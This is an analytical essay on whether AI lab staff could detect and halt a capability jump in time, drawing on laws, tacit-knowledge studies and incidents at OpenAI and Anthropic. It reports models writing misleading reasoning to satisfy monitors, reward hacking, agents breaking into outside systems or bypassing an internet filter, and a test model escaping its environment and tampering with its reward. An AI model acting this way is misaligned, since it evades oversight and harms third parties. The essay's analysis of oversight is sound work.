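Kwon and Casper examined three American measures and the European Union's AI Act as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use, but only of models used "extensively", a term neither defines. The proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand code and model weights, but it has no enforcement mechanism for systems that never leave the company. The European Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It requires a new assessment when the capabilities of the riskiest general-purpose models change materially, but the company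 judges what counts as material.

The two state laws may also alert a government too late. They rely on quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but a lab can keep adjusting an internal model with no release to mark the change. Suppose a jump is equally likely to begin on any day of a 91-day quarter and leaves a two-month window to act. A government that needs 28 days to respond must then hear about the jump within 32 days. Its chance of doing so through the next summary is 32/91, or about one in three, even if it has emergency powers and the summary describes the jump clearly. The summaries also contain no underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification.

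Voluntary publication has similar gaps. Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model, which does not help the public learn about models it never releases. Its risk reports cover some internal models, but the first two appeared six months apart, in February and August 2026. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, so its information was already a month old when it was published.

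### Employees who see no more than the public

The insider argument treats a lab's staff as a single group. Stix and colleagues note that a lab might give access to a new model to the whole company, to chosen teams or projects, or to a few individuals. In the narrowest case, only the chief executive might have access, or only the top managers and not the board. They add that AI systems could eventually be the only users.

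OpenAI has used at least the middle arrangement. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products, to protect against espionage. During the development of o1, staff on the project had to check that a colleague also belonged to it before they discussed it in shared offices. o1 was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, the type that brought the one-off jump in Epoch AI's measurements. So in the case closest to a real jump at OpenAI, many employees were not supposed to know about the work until the company told them.

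A simple calculation shows how much siloing matters. Let q be the share of staff with access to the newest model and k the number of worried employees. If worry and access are unrelated, the chance that at least one worried employee has access is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Shlegeris's thought experiment has ten worried people. If a third of the staff have access to a new model, P, the chance that at least one of the ten has access, is 98 per cent. It is 50 per cent if 200 people out of 3,000 have access, roughly the proportion in *AI 2027*, and 6.5 per cent if only 20 do. In reality worry and access are related, and worried people could be either more or less likely than their colleagues to have access. A lab that wants its safety team to test a model has to let the team see it, while a lab that fears leaks may exclude the people most likely to object.

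Employees may not be able to tell whether a lab is restricting access to a model out of caution or secrecy. Stix and colleagues recommend that labs give staff different levels of access according to need, and perhaps security clearance, to reduce the risk of theft and misuse. They also warn that narrow access can weaken accountability, so they propose a special board to oversee internal deployment, and disclosure of a model's abilities to cleared staff and government agencies. Without measures like these, every improvement in a lab's security makes a given employee less likely to notice a jump.

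A small group at a lab can hide the result of a large training run from the rest of the company, but the run itself is hard to hide, since it occupies many chips that other teams want and needs engineers to keep it going. Colleagues may know that a run has finished without learning how well the model did, or may be falsely told that it did poorly. So far, labs have had a strong reason not to keep such secrets, because a lab gains most from a model when many researchers use it. That reason weakens as AI agents take over the research, since a few managers could then put a new model to work on a large scale without giving it to their staff.

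Seniority doesn't guarantee knowing what a lab is doing either, as the experience of OpenAI's board suggests. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, though he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board wasn't told about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge how well these worked.

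Toner was one party to a bitter dispute. Bret Taylor, the chair of the new board, responded that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it. ChatGPT was also a new way of offering an existing kind of model rather than a capability jump, and OpenAI did not expect it to attract much attention. Still, if her account is right, junior employees who worked on the product knew about it before the directors with legal authority over the company, so even inside one lab, the people who see a model first may not be the ones who can stop it.

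People with access to a new model do not always notice what it can do. According to Axios, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability by the time it assessed Model 2, which made the company less confident in its assessment. A test that the previous model nearly completed cannot show how much better the next one is. Mills's sources say researchers used to follow a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering, but the most advanced internal models sometimes omitted that reasoning or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy a monitor. An employee who relied on test scores and written reasoning could therefore underestimate a model they used every day.

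### How slowly labs have spotted their own incidents

Nobody has published figures for how long a lab takes to notice a jump, but there are dates for incidents in which a lab's own systems did something they should not have. The dates are only a proxy, but they can be used to test the assumption that staff quickly learn what is happening inside their company.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The company learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, in incidents dating back to April. The public heard about the earliest incidents at least three months after they happened, though Anthropic staff may have known sooner. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attacked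 in July, it went public before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents.

The longest gap involved a missing safeguard. Anthropic has classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, adds that the company had not noticed this earlier. The fault lasted eleven months even though Anthropic regarded the safeguard as important and had many worried employees. Mowshowitz's reading of the same risk report also lists a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

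These delays also affect reporting under the laws. Kwon and Casper list deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York for reporting serious incidents, but a company can only report incidents it has discovered.

If insiders took 44 days to notice a jump, the least time OpenAI could have taken to notice the incident with the Medicare files, and then needed 18 days for the other three steps, they would finish on day 62 and miss a two-month window. They would probably notice a jump sooner than an incident, because an incident may be a single action among millions in an agent's logs, whereas a jump changes the work of everyone who uses the model. The Anthropic staff who followed the Mythos run also saw the jump coming. But a jump has no victim to complain, as an incident often does, and people in a lab are pleased when a model improves and have less reason to investigate an improvement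 than a fault.

### Signs that an employee is badly placed

A worried employee can check in advance whether they would probably notice a jump. The simplest test is how they learned of the lab's last big model. If they heard through a company-wide announcement, a launch or a news story, they had no head start over at least part of the public. It is also a bad sign if they can't name the strongest model now in use inside the company, or if they got access to the last one weeks after the teams that trained it.

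An employee with access to a new model is unlikely to notice a jump if they give it only tasks that the previous model already handled. The new model will seem slightly faster or more pleasant. A colleague who keeps a set of problems that earlier models failed, and tries them on each new version, is more likely to notice. People who see test results only in the published system card or a manager's summary are also unlikely to notice, particularly if the previous model already scored close to the maximum on those tests.

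An employee may also notice organisational signs of a jump, such as computing power moving to an unexplained project or friends on another team no longer talking about their work. These signs often have innocent causes, such as a product launch or a fear of spies, but they mean the employee would have to rely on someone else to report a jump. If agents do most of a team's work and nobody regularly reads their logs, even the team's members may know no more than colleagues outside it.

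## Understanding the jump: knowledge of training that is not written down

The right response to a jump in capability depends on its cause. The gain may happen only once if a lab has fixed a fault that was holding its model back, but a larger gain may follow within weeks if the model has begun to improve the methods used to produce its successor. The insider argument relies on the assumption that lab staff can tell such cases apart sooner than anyone else, because much of what they know about a training run is never written down.

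### Lasers and bombs

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. As Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi feared that governments would plan science, and he argued that the state could never possess such personal knowledge, so only people who had practised research could manage science. The strong claim about AI labs has much the same structure. Such arguments favour practitioners, which is a good reason to examine the evidence closely.

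The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one, telephoned it, or taken on somebody who had worked there.

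Collins told Physics Today that readers of the articles had missed that the lead from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short. A long lead has too much inductance (a tendency to oppose sudden changes in current), which makes the laser fail. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near the electrode, while people who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench.

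The laboratories with working lasers could not have written this knowledge down, because they did not know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow these instructions found it impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One experimenter told Collins that he had four theories of how the device operated, and that they contradicted each other. He knew enough to build a laser but not to explain it, and someone responding to a capability jump needs an explanation.

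MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them. Some historical evidence supports this. According to Dennis, the Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to copy the American plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the original project. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, its designers had all of the first laboratory's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience may not fully explain the failures.

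Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. The delay helps governments trying to prevent proliferation because it gives them time to act. During a capability jump, governments would be the ones lacking the knowledge, so the delay would hurt them. Dennis also notes that tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

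These studies are about making things, but an official who wants to halt a lab does not have to train a model. The closer parallel is what weapons designers call judgment, the ability to evaluate what a seemingly minor design change will do. Dennis reports that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to acquire it, and that only 50 people in the United States had it even at the height of the Cold War. Staff at an AI lab need a similar ability to recognise which of many small changes to a training run altered the model.

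### What a report on a training run leaves out

This ability matters most in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its high-scoring behaviour is made more frequent. Each task has an environment, which includes the setting and a way of scoring the attempt. A model is reward hacking when it finds a way to earn the score without doing the task.

Lab staff know which environments were used in training, in what proportions, and which were added late, and outsiders seldom learn these details. Staff also know how the rewards are weighted against each other and which of them earlier models learned to exploit. They can compare this week's checkpoint with last week's, while the public sees only the finished model. They also know which test scores to distrust. For example, some tests in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview,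 give the model a secret side task in its instructions. The model may leak this secret more easily than a goal it already had, so a low score is less reassuring than it looks.

Anthropic wrote that caveat down, and much of what outsiders lack is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. A mixture of environments is a list that a lab could hand over in minutes. The company redacted parts of the same report but let its technical employees read them, and it promised to show them to some external reviewers. Outsiders lack this kind of knowledge only because the company keeps it secret, and a contract or a law could change that. Tacit knowledge is harder to share, because the people who have it may not realise that a detail matters or be able to put it into words.

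### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

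An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users score them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores 7.7 overall and the flattering one 6.3. If the primary signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the frank answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, even though the underlying scores are the same. Someone who knew that the weighting had changed would have had a reason to look for flattery.

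OpenAI's review included automated tests, a trial with a small number of users, and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff tried the model. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off but couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy did not come up explicitly in the hands-on testing, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the results of the automated tests and user trial, and launched the model.

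By Sunday 27 April, two days of public use had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The testers had already known something that the measurements did not show, but this did not change the decision to launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good, so testers' impressions may have more influence on future launches.

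### Three days of training on Mythos Preview

In February 2026, odd behaviour in Mythos Preview led Anthropic to discard three days of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, during reinforcement learning, the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had picked up the habit in environments whose instructions did mention one. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by filling its answers with disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this and changed the environments before it continued training.

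An outsider shown one of these comments would have taken it for a harmless quirk. The staff could trace it to its source because they knew which environments mentioned a reviewer, and they treated it as a sign that the model was addressing whoever scored its work. This is a good example of employees' knowledge changing what a lab did. But the only evidence for it is the company's own account, published six months later, and the decision was easier than those a jump would require. The rollback delayed the run by three days, whereas acting on the GPT-4o testers' doubts would have delayed a launch. The staff also had better evidence, because they could show one another a comment addressed to a reviewer who did not exist.

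Neither company needed a complete explanation before it acted. OpenAI withdrew its update and spent the following days trying to understand what had gone wrong. Anthropic could discard the three days because it knew when the behaviour had begun, though it had to find the cause before it could safely resume. During a jump, a lab could also halt a run or withdraw a model without knowing why its abilities had risen. A lack of tacit knowledge need not delay a halt, but it would delay the decision about when to restart and make the halt harder to justify to people who think the improvement is harmless.

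### What the staff did not know

Anthropic's staff were not always so well informed. The company tries not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, since doing so may teach the model to hide its real reasoning. But a technical error let the scoring code see that written reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning) points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The critics relied on Anthropic's disclosure and could not have found the error themselves, but Anthropic's staff also missed it for several training runs.

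Anthropic traced the problem to misconfigurations in its code and found other faults that had built up over time. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and it asked the people who built each one to test and repair it. Knowledge of a run is therefore spread across many people, and a worried employee may understand only a small part of it.

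Human judgment was not always better than automated checks, either. According to Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. OpenAI, by contrast, had trusted its measurements over its testers' impressions, and the impressions were right. Employees' intuitions about a model are useful evidence, but these two cases give no reason to think they are reliable enough to settle a dispute during a jump.

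It is harder to predict how behaviour seen in training will show up in use. Before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff, it had seen reward hacking that loosely resembled the reckless actions the model later took. Anthropic concedes that it was unclear how this would generalise and that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. The staff had the relevant observations, but no one had a theory for interpreting them.

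Anthropic has also had to correct its explanations. On 30 July it attributed the break-ins during its security tests to the models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation. In a follow-up published after the end of August, it withdrew part of that explanation. Its staff had reread the models' reasoning, rerun the models from various points with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. The staff now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. They also searched the models' training data for the origin of this bias and found no single root cause.

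More than a month therefore passed between the first explanation and the better one. The earlier estimate of the insiders' response time gave them a week to understand a jump. If they needed 32 days instead, their whole response would take 46 days, which is more than twice the original estimate but still within a two-month window. The 46-day figure may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic was not racing to stop anything. But Anthropic had complete transcripts of events that had already ended, while a jump would still be under way.

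### A discovery from outside the labs

Outsiders supplied part of the missing theory. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, working outside the frontier labs, trained GPT-4o further on examples of code with security holes. The model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task emergent misalignment. They could run the experiment through a service that OpenAI sold to its customers, without knowing how the company had trained the original model.

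The labs then began studying the subject. Anthropic researchers taught a model ways to cheat and trained it on real coding environments from the company's production runs. Once the model had learned to reward hack, it also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. By April 2026 Anthropic listed emergent misalignment among the sources of risk it checks for. In its tests, its training monitors reliably flagged all the data known to cause the effect and about 90 per cent of the reward hacks.

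A later Anthropic experiment went further than any outsider could have. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic concluded that heavy reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful actions to complete a task.

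So the general principle came from people with no inside knowledge, and only a lab could find out how far it applied to real training. Both contributions help anyone trying to interpret strange behaviour after a jump. But the exchange took about a year and a half, so during a jump people would have to rely on existing theory, which outsiders can read as easily as employees can if it is published.

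### How quickly the know-how spreads

Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. In Collins's study, laser laboratories had learned to build their devices through twelve links, four of which involved a person making a long-term move. People move between AI labs too, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A researcher who has changed employers can tell an official how labs usually balance rewards or which tests are easy to game. But they stop learning about their old lab's training runs the day they leave, so they may know little about the run that produced a jump.

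Rivals can also reach the same result independently. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser. Epoch AI put open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. This suggests most of the know-how behind a new model does not stay in one company for long. Academics could use an open model of similar ability to run experiments that previously only the lab's staff could run.

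Four months is still twice the two-month window the insider argument depends on. If the window were a year, outsiders could study an equivalent model for most of it. Even then, they might not learn what caused the original jump, because another developer can match a model's performance by a different method. The four-month figure also applies to ordinary competition, and a lab that had just jumped ahead might be harder to catch.

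Evaluators with access to the lab could learn about the run itself much sooner. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its security incidents lets employees share confidential information, which matters because their tacit knowledge spreads through conversation. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. If evaluators needed all of that time to understand a jump, their total response time would be 84 days, too long for a two-month window. If they needed only six days, as METR did to piece together what OpenAI's agents had done in the July attack on Hugging Face, the total would be 34 days. Both totals depend on staff being willing to talk to the evaluators.

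Evaluators' questions can also help the staff. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a group that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, dating from January.

The knowledge that only employees have is thus fairly small. It is the recent, unrecorded history of one run, including which change the team made just before the scores rose, which strange outputs the model had long produced, and which tests people had privately stopped trusting. For the first week or two after a jump, hardly anyone else could know these things. An evaluator with every file might still not know what to ask about, as visitors to the laser laboratories found. Some scientists there answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors left without details they hadn't realized were important. To help an outsider understand a jump in time, an employee would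 have to offer such details unprompted, and would need the company's permission to do so.

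## Moving a decision: informal pressure compared with formal rules

An employee who understands a jump still needs somebody with authority to act on it. Staff can press the leadership informally, through private conversations, arguments in internal channels and the possibility that they will resign. Alternatively, the company can adopt a formal rule in advance, under which a particular test result or incident leads to a stop. The insider argument depends on employees having the informal route and on that route being fast. If the other three steps take insiders 14 days, as assumed earlier, they have up to 46 days of a two-month window to get a decision.

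### Why leaders listen to their staff

Staff have leverage mainly because the best of them are hard to replace. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top machine-learning researchers are so scarce that pay packages for a few reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Their employers also let them speak unusually freely on X, where they celebrate their results, mock rivals and comment on the AI race. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

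Researchers can put pressure on a company without openly threatening anything. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies give way partly because they fear their staff will see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He also thinks that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, so some of the pressure works because leaders agree with it.

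The fear of losing staff can buy some concessions more easily than others. Suppose that n employees object to a decision, that each would resign with probability p if the leadership ignored them, and that each resignation would cost the company v. On financial grounds alone, the leadership should concede if

n × p × v > C

where C is the cost of conceding. Take p as 10 per cent and v as $20 million, both invented figures. Fifty objectors then represent an expected loss of $100 million, which is ample reason to drop an embarrassing political position. If halting a large training run for a month cost $1 billion, it would take more than 500 objectors to make the halt worth the money. A newly hired safety researcher would probably have a much lower v than a star, so a group of recruits would have to be larger still.

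Private conversation can change what leaders believe without anyone losing anything, but its reach depends on whom an employee knows. Large labs divide responsibilities among groups, so someone the head of policy trusts may have no way to reach the person who can stop a training run. Arguing in an internal channel reaches more people and shows how many colleagues agree. It also damages goodwill less than a newspaper interview. If leaders come to see safety staff as a source of bad press, they may stop consulting them, and the staff would lose their quickest way to influence decisions.

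### Seven hundred signatures in November 2023

The largest display of staff power so far put a chief executive back in his job. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. According to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), around 500 employees initially signed a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate him, and more than 700 of about 770 had signed by the afternoon of Monday 20 November. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Personnel Today quotes their claim that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Altman announced his return on 22 November. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates his formal reinstatement to 29 November, when the company also named an initial new board of three.

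Senior executives had already tried persuasion. The signatories wrote that the remaining executive team had recommended that the directors resign, and that the directors had resisted, replying that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). If that account is accurate, the people with the best access to the board failed to persuade it over the weekend, and it gave way only after nine in ten employees had threatened to leave.

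The letter was probably decisive, but even this case depended on an outsider. The staff's threat was credible because a very large company had offered to hire them together. The case is also an awkward precedent for people who hope that staff will stop a dangerous project. The directors were the only people with legal authority over the chief executive, and the staff overruled them within days. Taylor, the later chair, has denied that the dismissal was about safety. But if a cautious board ordered a halt during a jump, the same staff could reverse it in the same way.

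### State bills and a president's donations

In 2026 some OpenAI researchers turned their attention to the company's politics. In April OpenAI endorsed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in mid-May that it did not support the liability shield. The company then endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, this reversal came in the weeks after employees expressed disappointment.

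The same employees objected to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may spend unlimited sums on American elections). Brockman and his wife Anna had given it $25 million, and it opposed candidates who favoured strict AI laws. One employee told Transformer about a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, to clarify the company's relationship with the fund. On 1 June OpenAI said in a published statement that it did not direct the fund's activities. Some researchers publicly welcomed the statement.

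Staff got that statement within a month, but it may have given them less than they thought. Transformer found that the statement left out that Lehane had advised on the fund's creation. It also quoted the director of an affiliated group, who had written in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and the fund both deny that the company gave money. Employees outside the policy team can do little to settle such a dispute, so company leaders can satisfy their critics with an announcement that those critics can't verify.

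Brockman's own political giving took much longer to change. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* relayed a February *WIRED* report that his donations were making some employees uncomfortable. By then he had pledged a second $25 million to the fund. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that by July seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival group, Guardrails Alliance. That is less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had given, which suggests that the staff's influence came from their position at the company rather than their money.

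At the end of September Brockman told staff that he and his wife had no plans to give the fund more money. His message, quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (2026), complained that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), which draws on leaked internal messages, credits the staff. Brockman's own words support that, but he also wrote that the fund kept reflecting on the company, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, claimed the retreat as a victory for progressive campaigners. The fund kept the first $25 million. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that it was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

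OpenAI meanwhile became friendlier to regulation in general. On 22 August it asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) cautions against calling this a formal reversal, because OpenAI's letter a year earlier opposing fragmented state rules did not name SB 53. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced support for four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on standards for AI auditors.

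Researchers told Curi that they had helped push the company in this direction. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had debated a lot internally, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Lehane likewise wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of a recent jump in capabilities.

OpenAI abandoned the Illinois liability shield and published its statement on the super PAC before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so neither the break-in nor Astra can explain those decisions. Staff and outside critics were both pressing the company, and nothing published shows which mattered more. The company's own explanation is plausible for the decisions of August and September, which came after the break-in. Executives also had another motive. People close to the companies told Curi that, with some regulation looking inevitable, executives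 had begun trying to shape the rules in their favour.

Employees also can't object to a position they haven't heard about. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill privately, which Wiblin says made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington. After heavy public criticism online, Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Wiblin then urged its employees to press for more.

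### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026 employees of nearly a dozen companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which later had more than 1,200 signatories. They warned that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development.

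Anthropic endorsed the statement the day it was released, and OpenAI soon told Gold (2026), for *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that it agreed with potentially pacing development. If the staff had been pressing reluctant employers, this would have been a faster success than the one in November 2023.

But company leaders backed the petition too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A petition that management helped to write is poor evidence that staff can force management to act. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* also lists similar earlier proposals. Anthropic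 had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work, and Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an international body to vet advanced models.

The Hugging Face break-in is another reason for doubt. OpenAI had disclosed it one week before the statement appeared. On the day of publication, Altman said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, and he connected this with the break-in. When Lehane wrote 43 days later that OpenAI would work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, he cited Astra, Pachocki's essay, and evidence that AI was speeding up research, but did not mention the petition.

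The signatories had addressed the American government, which responded with a much weaker measure, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed at the end of September. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI tools do not break into computer systems. Truthout reports that Trump said afterwards that the industry should police itself. Such an agreement doesn't provide a way to slow several labs at once.

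The petition was a request to prepare. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it did not call for a stop or a pause, and that its signatories disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers the broad wording a strength, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to intervene. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition, so outsiders contributed too.

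The statement's most useful effect may be on the employees themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, signed because it created common knowledge, in which everyone knows that the others are worried and knows that the others know it too. An employee who objects during a jump takes less of a risk if more than a thousand colleagues have already signed something similar. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes an earlier letter on military uses of AI, whose signatories gave the same reason: they wanted each company's staff to know where the others stood. But both companies were reportedly negotiating then to accept the military contract terms that Anthropic had rejected.

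### Stops that followed tests and incidents

While staff were signing petitions, the labs stopped or delayed several pieces of work for other reasons. OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous ability, including High and Critical, and links them to safeguards. Lehane writes that the framework requires the company to slow or stop a system it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

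GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test the top level. Reuters reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. OpenAI restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model but did not keep it off the market. By Lehane's account, Astra also had to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before staff could use it widely inside the company. Such a check means that a worried employee does not have to persuade anyone to pause and evaluate the model.

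The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* says that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

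On 28 September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. OpenAI's leaders gave up this launch because of test results alone, though they had declined to do so when testers were uneasy about GPT-4o.

Anthropic said in its 31 August post about the discarded training on Mythos Preview that it had also stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It did this after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning in August after the Hugging Face break-in.

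Employees ran the tests and investigated the incidents in nearly all of these cases, so insiders were essential. But they did not have to persuade the leadership to act, because a rule or an obvious fault had already made some response necessary. The leadership only had to decide how much to do.

### A pledge that Anthropic could rewrite

A lab that writes its own rules can change them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports,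 such as the August report that covered Model 2.

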